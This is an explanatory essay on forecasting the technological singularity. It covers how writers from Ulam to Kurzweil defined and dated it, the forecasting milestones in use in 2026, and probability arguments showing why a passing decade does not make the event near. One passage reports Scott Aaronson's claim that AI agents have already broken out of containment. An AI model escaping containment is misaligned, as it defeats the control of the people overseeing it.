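# Singularity timing arguments: why being ten years closer to a possible singularity does not imply it is near

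## What is meant by the singularity and when people have dated it

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change becomes too fast for people to follow or predict, usually because machines have begun to improve themselves. Writers have discussed it since the 1950s, and several have predicted a year for it. If it happens, each decade that passes beforehand brings it ten years closer, but nobody can work out how much time remains without knowing the date. Being ten years closer therefore doesn't mean that the singularity is near, although people sometimes conclude that it does.

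A date for the singularity means little without a definition of the event. The writers who popularized the idea had different events in mind, so the singularity's onset, the moment it begins, depends on the definition.

### From von Neumann to Kurzweil

The word comes from mathematics, where a singularity is a point at which a function is undefined. The function 1/x has one at x = 0, and as x shrinks toward zero, 1/x grows without limit. The mathematician Stanislaw Ulam applied the word to history in *John von Neumann* (1958), an obituary of his friend, who was a pioneer of electronic computing. Ulam recalled a conversation about the ever faster progress of technology, which seemed to be approaching "some essential singularity in the history of the race", after which human affairs could not go on in their familiar form. This is Ulam's summary, not a quotation from von Neumann, and it includes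 no date and no mention of thinking machines. The singularity would begin when familiar human life stops, but Ulam did not say how an observer could recognize that moment.

The statistician I. J. Good introduced thinking machines to the discussion in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Because designing machines is one of those activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine, which could design a better one still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. The explosion would start when somebody built the first such machine, so its onset is fairly definite. Good thought it "more probable than not that, within the twentieth century," somebody would build one.

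Vernor Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University and science fiction writer, used "the Singularity" as the event's proper name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), an essay written for a NASA symposium, he said it would begin when technology created entities with greater than human intelligence. He saw four ways this could happen: a computer that "wakes up", a large network that wakes up together with its users, a link between person and computer so close that the user counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. He believed von Neumann had in mind normal progress, which Vinge thought would by itself yield a glut of technical riches but no singularity.

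Vinge first wrote that superhuman intelligence would come within thirty years, based largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He then noted the writer Charles Platt's complaint that AI enthusiasts had been making such claims for the previous thirty years. The date implied by "thirty years" gets later each time someone repeats the prediction, so Vinge also gave calendar years: "I'll be surprised if this event occurs before 2005 or after 2030." He allowed that it might never occur, in which case he expected hardware progress to level off in the early 2000s.

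The inventor Ray Kurzweil shifted the idea from machines alone to people joined with machines. In *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) described the singularity as "a future period" in which technological change is so fast and deep that it irreversibly transforms human life. He divided the history of the universe into six epochs. The first four are physics and chemistry, biology, brains, and technology; in the fifth, technology merges with human intelligence, and in the sixth, intelligence spreads through the universe. In a Q&A about the book, Kurzweil called machines of human-level intelligence "just the precursor" and said the singularity itself comes when technical progress outruns what an unenhanced human mind can follow. He dated it by extending curves of computing power: "I set the date for the Singularity … as 2045".

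In *The Singularity is Nearer* (2024), Kurzweil kept this date, writing that "long-term trends suggest that the Singularity will happen around 2045". He expects people to have merged with AI by then, by extending their brains with virtual neurons in the cloud. He also kept the earlier date he first gave in 1999 for human-level AI. His criterion is the Turing test, which an AI passes if it converses by text so well that nobody can tell it from a person, and he predicted that the test "would be passed by 2029".

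The predicted date of the singularity depends heavily on the definition, even within Kurzweil's own forecasts. He expects an AI that passes the test to have abilities that "go far beyond the best humans in most fields". If so, the singularity arrives in about 2029 by Vinge's definition, the arrival of greater than human intelligence, and in about 2045 by Kurzweil's. For someone who accepts all of Kurzweil's predictions in December 2026, the remaining time until onset is about three years under Vinge's definition and about nineteen under Kurzweil's.

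Even in Kurzweil's scheme, it is hard to say when the singularity begins. In 2005 he wrote that it "will begin with the fifth epoch", and in 2024 that passing the Turing test will bring people into that epoch. Together, these statements put the start in 2029. Perhaps 2029 opens the period and 2045 is its height. Another possible date is the early 2030s, when, by Kurzweil's figures, the computing power that industry adds in a single year will match the capacity of all living human brains. By the mid-2040s, the amount added each year will be a billion times greater. AI Impacts' *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), a critical summary of the book's argument, finds it unclear why the earlier milestone would not already be a profound and disruptive transformation. The objection seems right, since Kurzweil chose the factor of a billion and a smaller factor would have given an earlier year.

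By 2026 some people said the singularity was beginning or had recently begun. Sam Altman, chief executive of the AI company OpenAI, claimed in July that it had arrived, according to ABC News' *OpenAI CEO Sam Altman claims AI singularity has arrived* (2026). The payments company Stripe told investors in a letter that the singularity had begun on January 1, as TechSpot (2026) reported. In the letter, which FT Alphaville's *The silicon god delusion* quotes, Stripe's leaders called the term "fuzzy and perhaps already overworked" and pointed to a bend in long-run trends, such as a jump in the rate at which people start new firms, a test that has little to do with superhuman minds. Demis Hassabis, the founder of the AI laboratory DeepMind, has spoken more cautiously of standing "in the foothills of the singularity", as quoted in Axios' *AI's architects say the next era of human history is here*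 (2026). The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, a critic of the industry's claims, rejected the announcements in *Sorry, Sam and Elon, we have not reached the Singularity*, arguing that intelligence has many dimensions, which advance at different speeds. He doubted that there would ever be a single moment to call the singularity, and was sure that none would come this decade.

Stripe and Marcus could agree on every fact about AI and the economy in 2026 and still give different answers, because Marcus does not use "singularity" to mean a jump in new firms.

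### The milestones forecasters now use

For this reason, people who forecast AI professionally tend to date narrower events. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, a newsletter essay on the latest forecasts, Mowshowitz (2026) distinguishes six things people may be timing when they talk about AI "timelines", including the creation of a system with particular abilities, a given effect on the physical world, the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, and the death of everyone. A forecast of one of these can be badly wrong if it is read as a forecast of another.

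The best known of the newer milestones is artificial general intelligence, or AGI, an AI about as capable as people across most mental work. Like "singularity", the term is somewhat vague. Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, said in March 2026 that AGI already existed. Kahn (2026), in *Nvidia's Jensen Huang says 'We've achieved AGI.'*, reported that recent research papers had concluded the opposite and proposed new ways to measure AGI. A forecast of AGI is therefore of little use unless its author defines the term.

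The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, tries to avoid the difficulty by defining milestones in terms of choices an AI company would make. Its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) defines the arrival of an automated coder as the point at which such a company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, define the next milestone, a Superhuman AI Researcher, as the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers in the world without AI. They call a later milestone Top-Expert-Dominating AI, which is better than top human experts at virtually all tasks and could automate all white-collar work. Superintelligence usually means AI at or above this level, and Mowshowitz describes it as AI that can do approximately everything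 better than you can.

The choice in these definitions is hypothetical, so no company has to dismiss its engineers to find out what it would prefer. People could still argue over whether a milestone had passed, but staff inside the company can estimate the company's preference, while Ulam's description gives them nothing similar to estimate.

In *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario of how superhuman AI might arrive, Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) complained that claims about the future are "often frustratingly vague". They made concrete predictions so that others could judge years later who had been right. Narrow milestones also suit a process that may have no single starting moment. Mowshowitz makes this point about recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better AI, which then does the same. He writes that it will not start at a precise moment, but that it is still useful to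 speak of a point at which it has clearly begun in earnest.

### Dates as probabilities

A precise milestone still has an unknown date. Forecasters express what they believe about it with a probability distribution, which is a list of possible dates with a chance attached to each. The chances add up to 100%, and "never" can be one of the entries. If T stands for the year of the event and p(t) for the chance that T is the year t, three different years can serve as a summary of the whole list:

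- The most likely year, or mode, is the t for which p(t) is largest.
- The median is the first year by the end of which the chances add up to at least one half.
- The mean is the average of all the years, each weighted by its chance: the sum of t × p(t).

These can lie far apart. The table gives an invented forecast, with only seven possible years to keep the arithmetic short.

| Year of the event | Chance | Chance that it has happened by the end of that year |
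|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 20% | 20% |
| 2028 | 15% | 35% |
| 2029 | 10% | 45% |
| 2030 | 10% | 55% |
| 2035 | 20% | 75% |
| 2050 | 15% | 90% |
| 2080 | 10% | 100% |

(2027 and 2035 tie at 20%, so shift one point from 2035 to 2027 and the most likely year is 2027 alone.)

With that change the mode is 2027, the median is 2030 and the mean is about 2038. All three summarize the same opinion. A person who holds it thinks 2027 is more likely than any other single year, but that there is a 79% chance the event comes later. The mean is the most sensitive to remote possibilities. Changing the last entry from 2080 to 2180 makes the mean ten years later but doesn't change the mode or the median. If the last entry is "never", the mean is undefined, but the median is still 2030.

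*AI 2027* shows the difference between a most likely year and a median. Many readers thought its title gave the date by which its authors expected AGI. In November 2025 Kokotajlo and colleagues added a note saying that they did not know exactly when AGI would come, that 2027 had been their most likely year at publication, and that their medians were "somewhat longer". The median of such a forecast can be expected to fall later than the most likely year, because an event that has not happened yet could happen at any time from now on, and the later chances are spread thinly over many years. In reply to a reader, the AI Futures Project added that it expects growth in computing power and human labor to slow over time, which stretches the late part of the distribution.

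The older dates fit this scheme unevenly. Good's phrase "more probable than not" puts his median before the end of the twentieth century. Vinge gave a range but no probability that the date would fall outside it, and Kurzweil gave only a single year, 2045. Current forecasts are more detailed. In November 2026 Lifland and colleagues wrote that a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. If "likely" means a chance of more than half, 2027 is both the most likely year and the median. Mowshowitz put the chance somewhat under half. Members of Lifland's group gave chances of 35% to 65% that Top-Expert-Dominating AI comes before 2028, so their medians fall on both sides of the end of 2027.

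## Why "closer" does not give "near"

Some people conclude that the singularity is near without forecasting anything. They reason from the passing of time alone. For the decade from 2016 to 2026, the reasoning runs:

1. Ten years have passed since 2016.
2. The singularity will begin at some date T.
3. The remaining time was T − 2016 years in 2016 and is T − 2026 years now, so it has shrunk by ten years.
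4. Therefore the singularity is near.

Subtracting ten years from the wait is correct for every singularity date T, so it cannot show that T is close. The wait could have fallen from 12 years to 2, or from 500 to 490.

| Onset (T) | Remaining time in 2016 | Remaining time in 2026 | Share of the wait covered since 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2028 | 12 years | 2 years | 83% |
| 2045 | 29 years | 19 years | 34% |
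| 2126 | 110 years | 100 years | 9% |
| 2516 | 500 years | 490 years | 2% |
| Never | No end | No end | Undefined |

The last column is (2026 − 2016) / (T − 2016). Nobody can calculate it without T, so anyone who claims that most of the time between 2016 and T has already passed is relying on a guess at T.

The argument needs an extra premise to be valid. If "near" means at most twenty years away, the premise is that the singularity was at most thirty years away in 2016, since only then is it at most twenty years away in 2026. That premise is a forecast, and the passing of ten years is no reason to believe it. Defining "near" as a given probability within a given number of years leaves the same gap, because someone still has to estimate the probability. How ten years without a singularity should change that estimate depends on which dates the forecaster thought possible at the start.

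The argument also works equally well in every decade. If the singularity begins in 2516, a person who repeats the argument every ten years from 2026 to 2506 will say 49 times that it is near. By the twenty-year standard, the first 47 of those claims will be false.

Part of the argument's appeal probably comes from its wording. "Closer" compares two distances, while "near" compares one distance with a standard. Similarly, a child who has grown ten centimeters is taller than before but may still be short.

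People who say the singularity is ten years closer often also mean that AI improved a great deal in those ten years. That is a different argument, and it may be a good one. If every AI laboratory had closed in 2016, the argument from elapsed time would be just as strong as it is now, but the argument from progress would have no evidence to support it.

### Whether there is one fixed date

Even saying that the singularity is ten years closer assumes that it will happen. Vinge allowed that it might never happen, in which case the past ten years haven't brought it any closer.

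The answer can also depend on how the singularity is defined. Some writers expect future AIs to be as far beyond human understanding as people are beyond that of dogs. In *The Singularity Is Far* (2008), a blog post about Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson found this hard to believe because, above a certain threshold, all computers can simulate one another and differ only in speed. If minds are like this too, people could in principle understand anything a much faster mind did, although they might have to replay history in extreme slow motion. Change could then become too fast to follow at some date without ever becoming incomprehensible. When Anna Salamon questioned the analogy in the comments, Aaronson conceded that it was not all that strong.

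The claim also assumes that "the singularity" means the same event at the beginning and end of the decade. Kurzweil predicts human-level AI in 2029 and the singularity in 2045. If someone meant the 2045 event in 2016 and means the 2029 event now, their expected wait has fallen from 29 years to 3. Ten years of that drop come from the passage of time and 16 from the change of meaning. The opposite switch lengthens the wait from 13 years to 19, even though ten years have passed.

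ScentOfViolets, a commenter on Aaronson's post, thought such shifts would prevent the singularity from ever arriving. In the commenter's view, people soon take each new technology for granted and grow impatient for the next. If they saw a machine that learns as people do, they would say it wasn't really intelligent. Aaronson agreed that the singularity was a moving target, but said his post was about one particular version, in which people overcome death and misery by means such as uploading their brains to computers.

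The date may also depend on how much effort people make. The AI researcher Ben Goertzel called a 2006 talk *Ten Years to a Positive Singularity (If We Really, Really Try)*, and he gave a 2014 book of essays nearly the same title. The estimate could still be ten years after eight years had passed because his ten years begin when people start to try. Suppose the job takes ten years at full effort. After a decade at half effort, five years of full effort remain, and after a decade of no effort, all ten remain. Brian Wang made the same point about nanotechnology in the comments on Aaronson's post, saying that a lot of time can pass with almost no funding and bring the goal no closer.

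If the singularity ever begins, it will begin on one particular day, and each passing decade brings that day ten years closer whatever anyone does. But which day it is depends partly on decisions that people have not yet made. Forecasters can only estimate the date, and their estimates change with those decisions.

Each passing year may not bring a possible singularity a full year closer, because AI companies can delay their work. In November 2026, Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January. Pretraining is the first main stage of training, in which a model learns from a huge body of data. Anthropic wanted time to improve its security and the model's alignment, meaning how reliably the model acts as its makers intend. Amodei called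 six weeks very substantial in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

The six-week pause in pretraining delays the technology as a whole by much less than six weeks. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project reported that, in the group's model, the pause postpones dangerous AI capabilities by a median of only 2 to 3 days. That is between one and two hours for each day pretraining is delayed. Lifland thinks the model slightly underestimates the effect. The figure is low partly because Anthropic's other research continues during the pause. It also covers only part of what the company is doing. Roger Dearnaley, commenting on StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), pointed out that Anthropic is also moving a significant number of researchers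 from capabilities to safety work.

Other measures would have larger effects. Amodei has proposed a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a much stronger new model to help develop the next one, and Anthropic is trying a 14-day version. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, used the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long this would delay superintelligence. They say the delay is modest because research continues with the best model already in use, which is only slightly behind. Larsen and Dean (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, proposed limiting the share of computing power that companies use to make AI more capable.

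| Measure | Estimate by | Milestone | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six-week delay in pretraining at Anthropic | Lifland | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day waiting period | Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 weeks |
| 14-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 37 days |
| 60-day waiting period | Gould and Bostock | Superintelligence | 126 days |
| 60–90-day waiting period | Lifland | Superhuman AI Researcher | About 2 months |
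| 15% cap on computing power for capabilities research from January 2027 | Larsen and Dean | Intelligence explosion | About a year |

These estimates are not independent, since Larsen and Dean also write for the AI Futures Project, and Lifland stresses that the medians come from wide distributions. The estimates also start from the group's early dates. Two months is a much larger share of the remaining time for someone who expects a Superhuman AI Researcher in 2027 than for someone who expects one in 2060. None of the measures comes close to canceling out a decade, though the slowdown Lifland would prefer, lasting many years under an international agreement, might do so.

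### Halfway to 2045

Kurzweil's forecast sets a fixed date and does not depend on effort. He has predicted 2045 since 2005, so his predicted wait has shrunk by a year each year. The blog essay *Halfway to the Singularity* (2025) appeared on the twentieth anniversary of *The Singularity Is Near*, when 20 of the 40 years had passed. By December 2026, a little over half had passed.

The economist John Quiggin gave *The Singularity has been postponed* (2026), a reprint of his 2005 review of Kurzweil's book, the subtitle "Like fusion power, superhuman AI is 20 years away". Twenty years from 2026 is 2046, a year after Kurzweil's date. But the subtitle jokes that fusion has been about twenty years away for a very long time, and the wait for Kurzweil's date has fallen from 40 years in 2005 to 19 in 2026.

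Kurzweil's schedule is half over, but we are halfway to the singularity only if the schedule is right. If the singularity comes in 2105 instead, the first twenty years were a fifth of the wait, and if it never comes, they brought us no closer to it.

Even if a schedule turns out to be right, half the time does not mean half the progress. Suppose some ability starts at 1 and doubles every year for forty years. It reaches about a million after twenty years and about a trillion after forty. At the midpoint, half of the doublings are over, but the ability is only about a millionth of its final level. Someone could call this halfway if they measure progress in doublings, or barely begun if they measure it by the level reached.

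Kurzweil measured progress by the computing power that a thousand dollars buys. According to *Halfway to the Singularity*, he expected about 10¹⁶ operations per second by 2023 and 10²⁶ by the mid-2040s, but his later data show that the 2023 figure was about a hundred times too high. To reach 10²⁶ by 2045 from the lower starting point, computing power per dollar has to grow about 3.5-fold every year, instead of the 2.8-fold on the original schedule. The essay's estimate for 2045 is most likely 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶, and 10¹⁹ at best. By this measure, the world was well short of halfway to the singularity at the calendar midpoint.

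The essay also reports that American productivity growth slowed, from 112% between 1950 and 1984 to 73% between 1985 and 2019. This is a fair objection to Kurzweil's view that technology in general is speeding up, but it is weaker evidence about AI because the figures stop in 2019, before the present systems existed. The price of computing is also an incomplete guide to AI progress, because companies can get more computing power by spending more instead of waiting for prices to fall.

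### From "not shown to be near" to "far"

If the argument from elapsed time fails, the date is unknown. The lack of a good argument for an early date is not evidence of a late one.

In a 2008 post, Aaronson said he was not convinced that the singularity was near, whether "near" meant before 2045 or even before 2300. If forced to guess, he would say that human-level AI was "many more centuries or millennia" away.

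His most important reason was that researchers could not yet answer far easier questions that they would have to settle first. He compared AI with great mathematical problems such as Fermat's Last Theorem. Even the best mathematicians of earlier centuries could say almost nothing useful about how far they were from a proof. But being unable to judge the distance is a reason to give no date, or a very wide range of dates, rather than to favor millennia over decades.

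Aaronson also had reasons that do bear on the date. He thought that progress in transportation and energy had slowed, and that the life of an average American had changed more between 1900 and 1950 than between 1950 and 2000. He had also worked in AI, including programming robots to play soccer, and his impression was that the field was exciting but had a long way to go. This is evidence, though not strong evidence about AI, since software can improve quickly even when airplanes don't.

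Aaronson's estimate of centuries also assumed that there would be no "black swans", unforeseen events that change the whole problem. He said this was "far from a safe assumption". After the commenter Michael Vassar questioned the estimate, Aaronson restored a phrase from his first draft that allowed for such events. Goertzel's estimate of ten years was conditional too, because it depended on people trying hard.

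Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on the dangers of advanced AI, replied in the comments. He agreed that Kurzweil's curves did not help predict when AI would arrive, because that depended on fundamental breakthroughs. But he thought this left people with a very poor ability to predict the date in either direction. Something that nobody knows how to build will feel hard, and people can easily mistake that feeling for knowledge that it will take a long time. He wrote that Aaronson was "confusing your ignorance of AI's key with a positive knowledge of its difficulty". Yudkowsky contrasted AI with making a star out of hydrogen. Astronomers understand what that takes well enough to know that a clever shortcut is unlikely, but nobody understood AI well enough to rule one out.

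Aaronson answered that he claimed little positive knowledge and was only giving a probabilistic guess. That is a reasonable defense of guessing, but it doesn't explain why the guess should be so late. Someone who is very unsure should spread the probability over a wide range of dates, including some early ones.

Aaronson thought the real disagreement was over the word "key". Yudkowsky wrote as if one discovery might open the door, whereas Aaronson thought AI was like cancer or climate change, a problem with "a million little keys" that open doors onto further locked doors. On Yudkowsky's view, AI could arrive soon after a period in which it looked hopeless, but such a surprise was much less likely if Aaronson was right. Another commenter, William Newman, accepted that AI would need several insights but still expected it within decades. He guessed from the number of genes that lay out a baby's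 brain that a system able to learn as well as a baby would be no more complicated than the Unix operating system, and that its design would come about ten years after adequate hardware.

Yudkowsky developed his side of the argument in *There's No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), where his best-known example is the airplane. In a 1908 speech, reproduced in Great Aviation Quotes' *Predictions*, Wilbur Wright recalled saying to his brother Orville in 1901 "that men would not fly for 50 years", but the brothers flew in 1903. Yudkowsky's other main example is the physicist Enrico Fermi, who in 1939 was 90% confident that a self-sustaining chain reaction in uranium was impossible, and three years later oversaw the first one.

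Yudkowsky argues that "fifty years" often means little more than "I don't see how to do it", and that an inventor can feel this way whether success is fifty years away or two. He does not claim that an event is close whenever an expert calls it distant. People also said that flight was decades away when it really was decades away. To know that AGI is decades off, researchers would have to know which pieces are missing and how hard each is to find, and they are unlikely to know that until they have nearly finished.

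Yudkowsky once tried to find out whether skeptical experts had such knowledge. At a conference, most of a panel of well-known AI researchers agreed that AGI was very far off. He asked them to name the least impressive thing that they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two of them tentatively suggested emptying a dishwasher without breaking anything and scoring 80% or more on Winograd schemas, short puzzles that require working out what a pronoun refers to. Within months a new method reached about 70% on the puzzles, still short of the 80% threshold. Yudkowsky took the silence to mean that the panel's confidence about the distant future did not come from any worked-out model of progress.

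Two famous surprises can't show how often experts are surprised. Yudkowsky chose them because the experts were wrong, and a fair count would have to include technologies that people called fifty years away and that took that long or never came. Aaronson had also disputed the nuclear case in 2008, saying that physicists in the 1930s quickly understood that a country could build a bomb if it turned itself into a uranium factory. The examples do show that experts can badly misjudge difficulty shortly before success. That weakens confident claims that AGI is near as much as claims that it is far, and Yudkowsky doubts that anyone can reliably time such developments more than a year or two ahead.

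In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (September 2026), Aaronson reversed his position. He wrote that the singularity "*has already started*" but is "wildly unevenly distributed", and that Yudkowsky had been right about the greatest challenge of their lifetimes while he himself had been wrong. He recalled that in about 2006, skeptical computer scientists said they would worry once AI agents broke out of containment and AI solved major mathematical problems, even the Millennium Problems, seven problems that each carry a million-dollar prize. Both had now happened. OpenAI had just published a solution to the Millennium Problem on the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. Aaronson was impatient with people who set a test for AI and then dismiss the test once AI passes.

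Aaronson changed his mind between his 2008 and 2026 posts because he had new evidence, not because eighteen years had passed. His 2008 estimate put the singularity centuries away, so eighteen years should have shortened the wait only slightly. Instead the wait dropped to nothing. He had also changed what he meant by the singularity. In 2008 he meant escaping death by uploading brains, which nobody can do in 2026, and now he means what someone in 2006 would have recognized as its beginning. But the change of meaning doesn't excuse the old forecast, since in 2008 he also put human-level AI centuries or millennia away.

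Writers who still doubt that a singularity is close are not necessarily making the mistake that Yudkowsky found in Aaronson's post. Ramez Naam, a science fiction writer and futurist, disputes in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026) that AI's growing role in building better AI will lead to a runaway. His claim is about how AI development works, so evidence can support or undermine it. The philosopher Dan Williams, in *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (2026), separates the direction in which AI is heading from the speed and scale of the change. As his title suggests, he thinks that the people who expect superintelligence soon are right about the direction, but someone can agree with them about that and still think their timing is wrong by decades.

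## How the expected wait changes when years pass without the event

If a forecaster spreads the probability over many possible dates, a year without a singularity usually shortens the expected wait by less than a year, and can even lengthen it.

The invented forecast with seven possible years gave 2027 a chance of 20%. Its mean date was 2038, so at the end of 2026 the expected wait is 12 years. If 2027 ends without the event, the forecaster deletes that year and scales up the other chances to total 100%. The mean date is now about 2041, and the expected wait is nearly 14 years. Each of the six remaining dates is a year closer, but the average wait is longer because the shortest wait has dropped out of the average.

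### The rule for a quiet year

Two quantities describe this effect at any date s:

- The hazard rate h(s) is the chance per year that the event happens at s, given that it has not happened yet.
- The mean remaining time m(s) is the average wait still expected at s, given that the event has not happened yet.

To see how they are related, let a short time d pass, such as a day, measured as a fraction of a year. With chance h(s) × d the event happens during that day, and the wait is practically zero. Otherwise the forecaster has waited for d and still expects to wait m(s + d). The expected wait at the start is the average of these two outcomes, weighted by their chances:

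m(s) = (1 − h(s) × d) × (d + m(s + d))

Multiplying this out and dropping the terms that contain d², which are tiny for a short d, gives

m(s + d) − m(s) = (h(s) × m(s) − 1) × d

The mean remaining time therefore changes at a rate of h(s) × m(s) − 1 years per year. The −1 accounts for the time that has passed, and h(s) × m(s) corrects for having ruled out an early date. This product is zero only if the hazard rate is zero, so the mean remaining time falls by a full year for each year that passes only while the event has no chance of happening.

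If the expected wait is 50 years and the hazard rate is 1% per year, the expected wait shrinks by half a year for each year that passes without the event. At 2% it stays the same, and at 4% it grows by a year.

Statisticians call m(s) the mean residual life and use it for machine parts, insurance and medical studies. Guess and Proschan (1985), in their survey *Mean Residual Life*, calculated it from Bjerkedal's 1960 data on 72 guinea pigs infected with tuberculosis. The animals lived for 142 days on average. None died in the first 42 days, so the average remaining life fell by one day each day. By day 79 it was down to 79 days, but then it began to rise, and the six animals still alive after day 249 had 208 days left on average. The average rose because the weaker animals had died and it now covered only the hardier ones, not because surviving lengthened any animal's life.

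A singularity would happen only once, so nobody can measure its mean remaining time from data, as one can for the guinea pigs in Bjerkedal's study. The mean is instead an average over the dates one forecaster considers possible, and it is only as reliable as the probabilities the forecaster assigns to them.

### Four beliefs with the same expected wait

Four forecasters in 2026 could all expect an average wait of 50 years and still disagree about how that average should change if ten years pass without a singularity.

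If someone is certain that the singularity will begin exactly 50 years from now, they will expect to wait 40 more years after ten have passed. The hazard rate is zero until the known date, so each year that passes shortens the expected wait by one year. The same applies to Kurzweil's date of 2045 if a reader treats it as certain.

**Any time within 100 years.** Another forecaster is sure that the singularity will come within a century but thinks each year is equally likely. After ten years without it, the average wait has fallen from 50 years to 45. The hazard rate has risen slightly, from 1% to 1.1% per year, because the probability is now spread over 90 years instead of 100. This belief would suit someone who is confident that researchers will succeed by a deadline but has no idea when.

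If the hazard rate is constant at 2% per year, the expected wait stays at 50 years, even after a decade or a century without the event. Ord (2023) calls such a wait memoryless in *The Lindy Effect*, a paper on why some things can be expected to last longer the longer they have already lasted, and gives the decay of a radioactive particle as an example. For the singularity, this would mean that its arrival depends entirely on one discovery that is equally likely to come in any year, however long people have already searched. Yudkowsky's picture of a missing key resembles this if failed attempts never narrow the search.

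**A heavy-tailed distribution.** In a heavy-tailed distribution, very long waits have a substantial probability. For example, in the Lomax distribution with shape 2 and scale 50, the chance of still waiting after t years is (50 / (50 + t))². After t years without the event, the expected remaining wait is 50 + t years, so it grows from 50 to 60 years over the first decade. At the start, the event is more likely than not to come within 21 years, but there is a 1% chance that it takes more than 450 years. With a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, the chance of waiting that long is only about one in 8,000.

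The heavy-tailed belief would suit someone who does not know how hard it is to bring about a singularity. Suppose the problem is equally likely to be easy, with a mean wait of 10 years, or hard, with a mean wait of 90 years, and the hazard rate is constant in each case. The expected wait is 50 years. Ten years without a singularity are much more likely if the problem is hard, so after that time the chance that it is hard has risen to about 71%, and the expected remaining wait is about 67 years. The Lomax distribution results from spreading the belief over all positive hazard rates in a particular way, with an average rate of 4% per year at the start and 3.3% after ten years without a singularity.

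The problem has not become harder in those ten years. As Ord writes of similar cases, "The change is in the observer, not in the object being observed." The forecaster now gives the later dates more weight.

The expected wait can grow even if the forecaster thinks the singularity becomes more likely with each year of work. Ord considers hazard rates that rise with a power of the elapsed time, such as its square, but whose overall scale is unknown. If the scale could be anywhere from zero to some maximum, the distribution still has a heavy tail, so the expected remaining wait eventually grows. This doesn't happen if the hazard rate rises exponentially. The growth also fades if the forecaster is sure the hazard rate stays above some minimum. For example, someone who is certain it will never be below 1% per year can never have an expected wait of more than 100 years.

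The table compares the four beliefs, including the chance of a singularity within ten years as a measure of how near it is.

| Belief | Hazard rate at the start | Expected wait after ten quiet years | Chance within ten years, at the start | Chance within ten years, after ten quiet years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known date | 0% | 40 years | 0% | 0% |
| Any time within 100 years | 1% | 45 years | 10% | 11% |
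| Constant hazard rate | 2% | 50 years | 18% | 18% |
| Lomax | 4% | 60 years | 31% | 27% |

By this measure, a decade without the event brings the singularity slightly nearer for the forecaster with a 100-year deadline and moves it further away for the one with the heavy tail. It makes no difference under a constant hazard rate or for the first forecaster, whose date, now 40 years away, is still outside the ten-year window.

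The table also shows that the mean wait is a poor guide to how near a singularity is. In 2026, all four forecasters expected a wait of fifty years, but the chance they gave of a singularity within the decade ranged from zero to almost a third.

The expected waits in these examples change at a steady rate because of the distributions chosen. Di Crescenzo and Paolillo (2020), in *Analysis and applications of the residual varentropy of random lifetimes*, describe the one family of distributions in which the mean remaining time is linear, m(t) = at + b. With b = 50, setting a to −1/2 gives the 100-year deadline, 0 gives the constant hazard rate and 1 gives the Lomax distribution. The known date is the limit as a approaches −1. Most forecasts are outside this family, and their expected waits can fall in some years and rise in others, as the guinea pigs' did.

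### Why expected dates slip

The expected date of the event is today's date plus the expected wait, s + m(s). Each year, today's date advances by one year and the wait changes by h(s) × m(s) − 1, so the expected date changes by h(s) × m(s). Neither h(s) nor m(s) can be negative, so if the only news is that nothing has happened, the expected date can stay the same or move later, but never earlier. Guess and Proschan include this among the conditions a function must meet to be the mean remaining time of any distribution.

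The four forecasters all start in 2026 with an expected date of 2076. By 2036, the date is still 2076 for the one who was certain of it, but for the others it has moved to 2081, 2086 and 2096. The 20-year shift is the correct response for someone who began with a heavy-tailed belief and has learned only that the singularity has not happened yet, although it looks like a failed prediction.

Similarly, the median date, by which half the probability has accumulated, can only stay the same or move later, because ruling out early dates raises the probability of the later ones. In the invented forecast, one year without the event moves the median from 2030 to 2035. The jump is so large partly because the forecast has no dates between those two years.

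Even so, a sound forecaster should not expect the date to slip on average. With a constant hazard rate of 2% a year, the event has an 18% chance of coming within the first ten years, on average in about the fifth year. In the other 82% of cases, the expected date moves from 2076 to 2086. The average over both outcomes is still 2076. Anyone who looks back on the forecast after ten years without the event sees only the outcome in which the date slipped.

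Some slippage is therefore not evidence of bad forecasting, but slippage over many decades can be. Someone who says every year that the singularity is 20 years away could be consistent, since a constant hazard rate of 5% per year always implies an expected wait of 20 years. But the same rate implies a 95% chance that the event comes within 60 years. If 60 years pass without it, either something unlikely has happened or the assumed rate was too high, and a forecaster who still says "20 years" is ignoring evidence about the rate.

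Kurzweil has predicted a singularity in 2045 for more than twenty years. If 2045 was his average over a range of possible dates, it should have moved later as some of those dates passed without a singularity. He can consistently keep 2045 if he never gave the earlier dates any significant chance, or if encouraging news has moved the average earlier by the same amount.

### If the event may never come

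All four beliefs assume that the singularity will happen eventually. If there is any chance that it never will, the mean remaining time is infinite and the rule no longer gives a useful answer. A forecaster can instead track the probability that it happens in the next year or decade and the probability that it ever happens.

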